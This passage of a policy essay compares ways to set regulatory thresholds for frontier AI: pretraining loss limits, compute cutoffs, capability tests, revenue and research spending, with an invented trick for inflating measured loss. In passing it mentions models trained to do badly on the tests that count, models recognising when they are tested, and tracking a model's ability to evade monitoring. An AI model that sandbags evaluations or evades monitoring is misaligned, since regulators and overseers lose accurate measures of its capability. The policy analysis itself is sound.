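凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, adds that the earlier reasoning model o1 scored 142.5 with nearly the same loss as GPT-4o. A loss limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but few people would dispute that o3 was better than GPT-4o.

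Kaplan also expects a loss limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that a model will pursue something its makers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, practice tasks that reward a model for success. According to 凤凰网科技, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Switching to reinforcement learning to comply with the limit would be designing to the line with a harmful side effect, as when Japanese carmakers added weight to their cars.

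#### How a developer could cheat on loss

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model. A simple invented trick shows how. The developer takes the model's probabilities, reduces each by 10 per cent and spreads the spare 10 per cent evenly over all the possible tokens. The model's first choice at every step stays the same, so it can still write the same answers. But its measured loss rises by nearly

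−ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's recent models progressed at a pace of about 0.156 a year. At that pace, the trick would hide about eight months of progress.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a Z, but it can still be very capable. Auditors who read the training code would catch either trick. They would find it harder to judge a company that switched from training its model to predict the next token to training it to predict several at once, because the company might have a good technical reason for the change.

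A more capable model can also have a higher loss when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate of two models, because it penalises a rise in confidence without a sufficient rise in accuracy. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Another answers with 99 per cent confidence and is right 92 per cent of the time. The second is more accurate, but its loss is 0.38 against 0.33, because each confident mistake adds heavily to the loss.

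Comparing companies raises a further problem, since they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models seem closer to a shared limit. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a proposal for adjusting such scores, starts from the total for a whole text:

total loss = number of tokens × ln(perplexity)

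Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another divides it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. Both have a total loss of 1,040, so they predict the passage equally well. Comparing total losses makes the token problem fairly easy to solve, provided everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare that text without much trouble.

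#### Progress stored up behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. They are more worried about what happens while a limit is in force. Companies would keep looking for better pretraining methods even if they couldn't use them in a full-sized run. If efficiency tripled during a one-year limit, a company could train a model with three times the effective compute as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and use them to get far ahead.

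They still favour the proposal. A delay gives people more time even if some of it is lost later, and officials could lift a limit gradually. They would also limit research into pretraining methods. They doubt that a loss limit alone can last, because post-training may already be able to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技, he would track it alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

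A score for overall capability is closer still to what regulators care about, but developers can influence that too. Epoch AI warns that they can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are. They can also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and reports them whatever the outcome. If a high score brought legal duties, developers might instead train a model to do badly on the tests that count. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this to become more common.

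Replacing weight with stall speed for light-sport aircraft avoided this problem, because a designer can lower an aircraft's stall speed only by making it able to fly more slowly. A higher loss or a lower test score, however, doesn't guarantee a weaker AI model. Moving the measure closer to the target therefore reduces drift, but it can make it easier to design a product that lands just on the preferred side of the cutoff. The number of computing operations is harder to disguise, since a developer who wants to report fewer has to use fewer, hide some or get ability from another model.

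### Rules for companies

Lawmakers can also classify developers instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose doing this by research spending, possibly with a cutoff of around $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company above the cutoff would have duties covering all its work, including models it uses only internally, and it could not escape them by training one model with slightly fewer operations. This suits a period when ability comes from many sources, because reasoning models and distilled models are covered if their developer is.

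The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers to exempt small companies based on revenue rather than compute. It has an obvious interest because it invests in many AI startups, but revenue is easy to check, and California already uses it as a test for the heavier duties in SB 53.

Bommasani and colleagues were more doubtful in their report for California's governor. They thought general thresholds based on a developer's size were mostly undesirable for AI, because a small company can build a very capable model and a large company in another industry may train only minor ones. They considered compute the most attractive measure of cost but wanted lawmakers to combine it with other measures. A second test can easily exclude a bank with $50 billion in revenue and a simple chatbot. A revenue test would miss a young laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell, but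 a test based on research spending would catch it. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found in 2024, was in that position in its first years.

A dollar figure seems much more stable than a compute figure. With inflation at 3 per cent, $500 million loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years, while a threefold yearly gain in efficiency leaves a compute cutoff 243 times too high. But this holds only if the aim is to pick out large companies. For a fixed danger, a spending test drifts faster than a compute test, because each dollar buys more operations as well as more capability per operation. If operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, they grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the capability that a dollar buys, in terms of effective compute, grows by

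3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.2

A rule for large companies works against a fixed danger only while those companies are its source. The rule could still provide warning, since large companies will probably reach most dangerous abilities first, but other measures must deal with the smaller developers that follow.

Companies can also try to avoid this kind of cutoff. They can move a laboratory into a separate firm, which SB 53 addresses by adding up the revenue of affiliates, or record research spending under another heading. Both are harder than they sound for a company with auditors and shareholders, and few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue under $500 million.

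### The measures compared

| Measure | Ease of measurement | Available before training? | Resistance to drift | Resistance to designing to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, with regular revisions | Easy with the developer's records | Yes | Good only if revisions are prompt | Fair, but weak against distillation and inference |
| Compute, tied to the largest run | Harder, as rivals' totals are secret | Yes, if officials publish the figure first | Good for the leading few, bad for a fixed danger | Fair, with the same weaknesses |
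| Compute filter, then tests | Easy first, expensive afterwards | The filter is, the results are not | Corrects wrongly caught models only | Fair for the filter, weaker for the tests |
| Pretraining loss | Moderate, with a shared text and auditors | As a forecast | Good for pretraining, poor for later gains | Poor without auditors |
| Capability tests | Expensive | No | Good while the tests stay hard enough | Poor if a low score brings an advantage |
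| Company revenue | Easy | Yes | Good for finding large companies | Good if affiliates count |
| Research spending | Moderate | Yes | Good for large companies, bad for a fixed danger | Fair |

Compute is still one of the few measures of a particular model that a regulator can obtain early and cheaply, which probably explains why critics propose adding to it more often than abolishing it. How lawmakers combine a second measure with compute matters as much as which measure they choose. Requiring a model to meet both tests spares more developers of harmless models, as California does by reserving its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. It also makes the rule easier to avoid, because developers need to stay under only one of the figures, as Nvidia did when its A800 escaped the 2022 chip rule. A rule that covers models meeting either test catches more of the dangerous models that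 compute misses. The EU takes this approach by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25.
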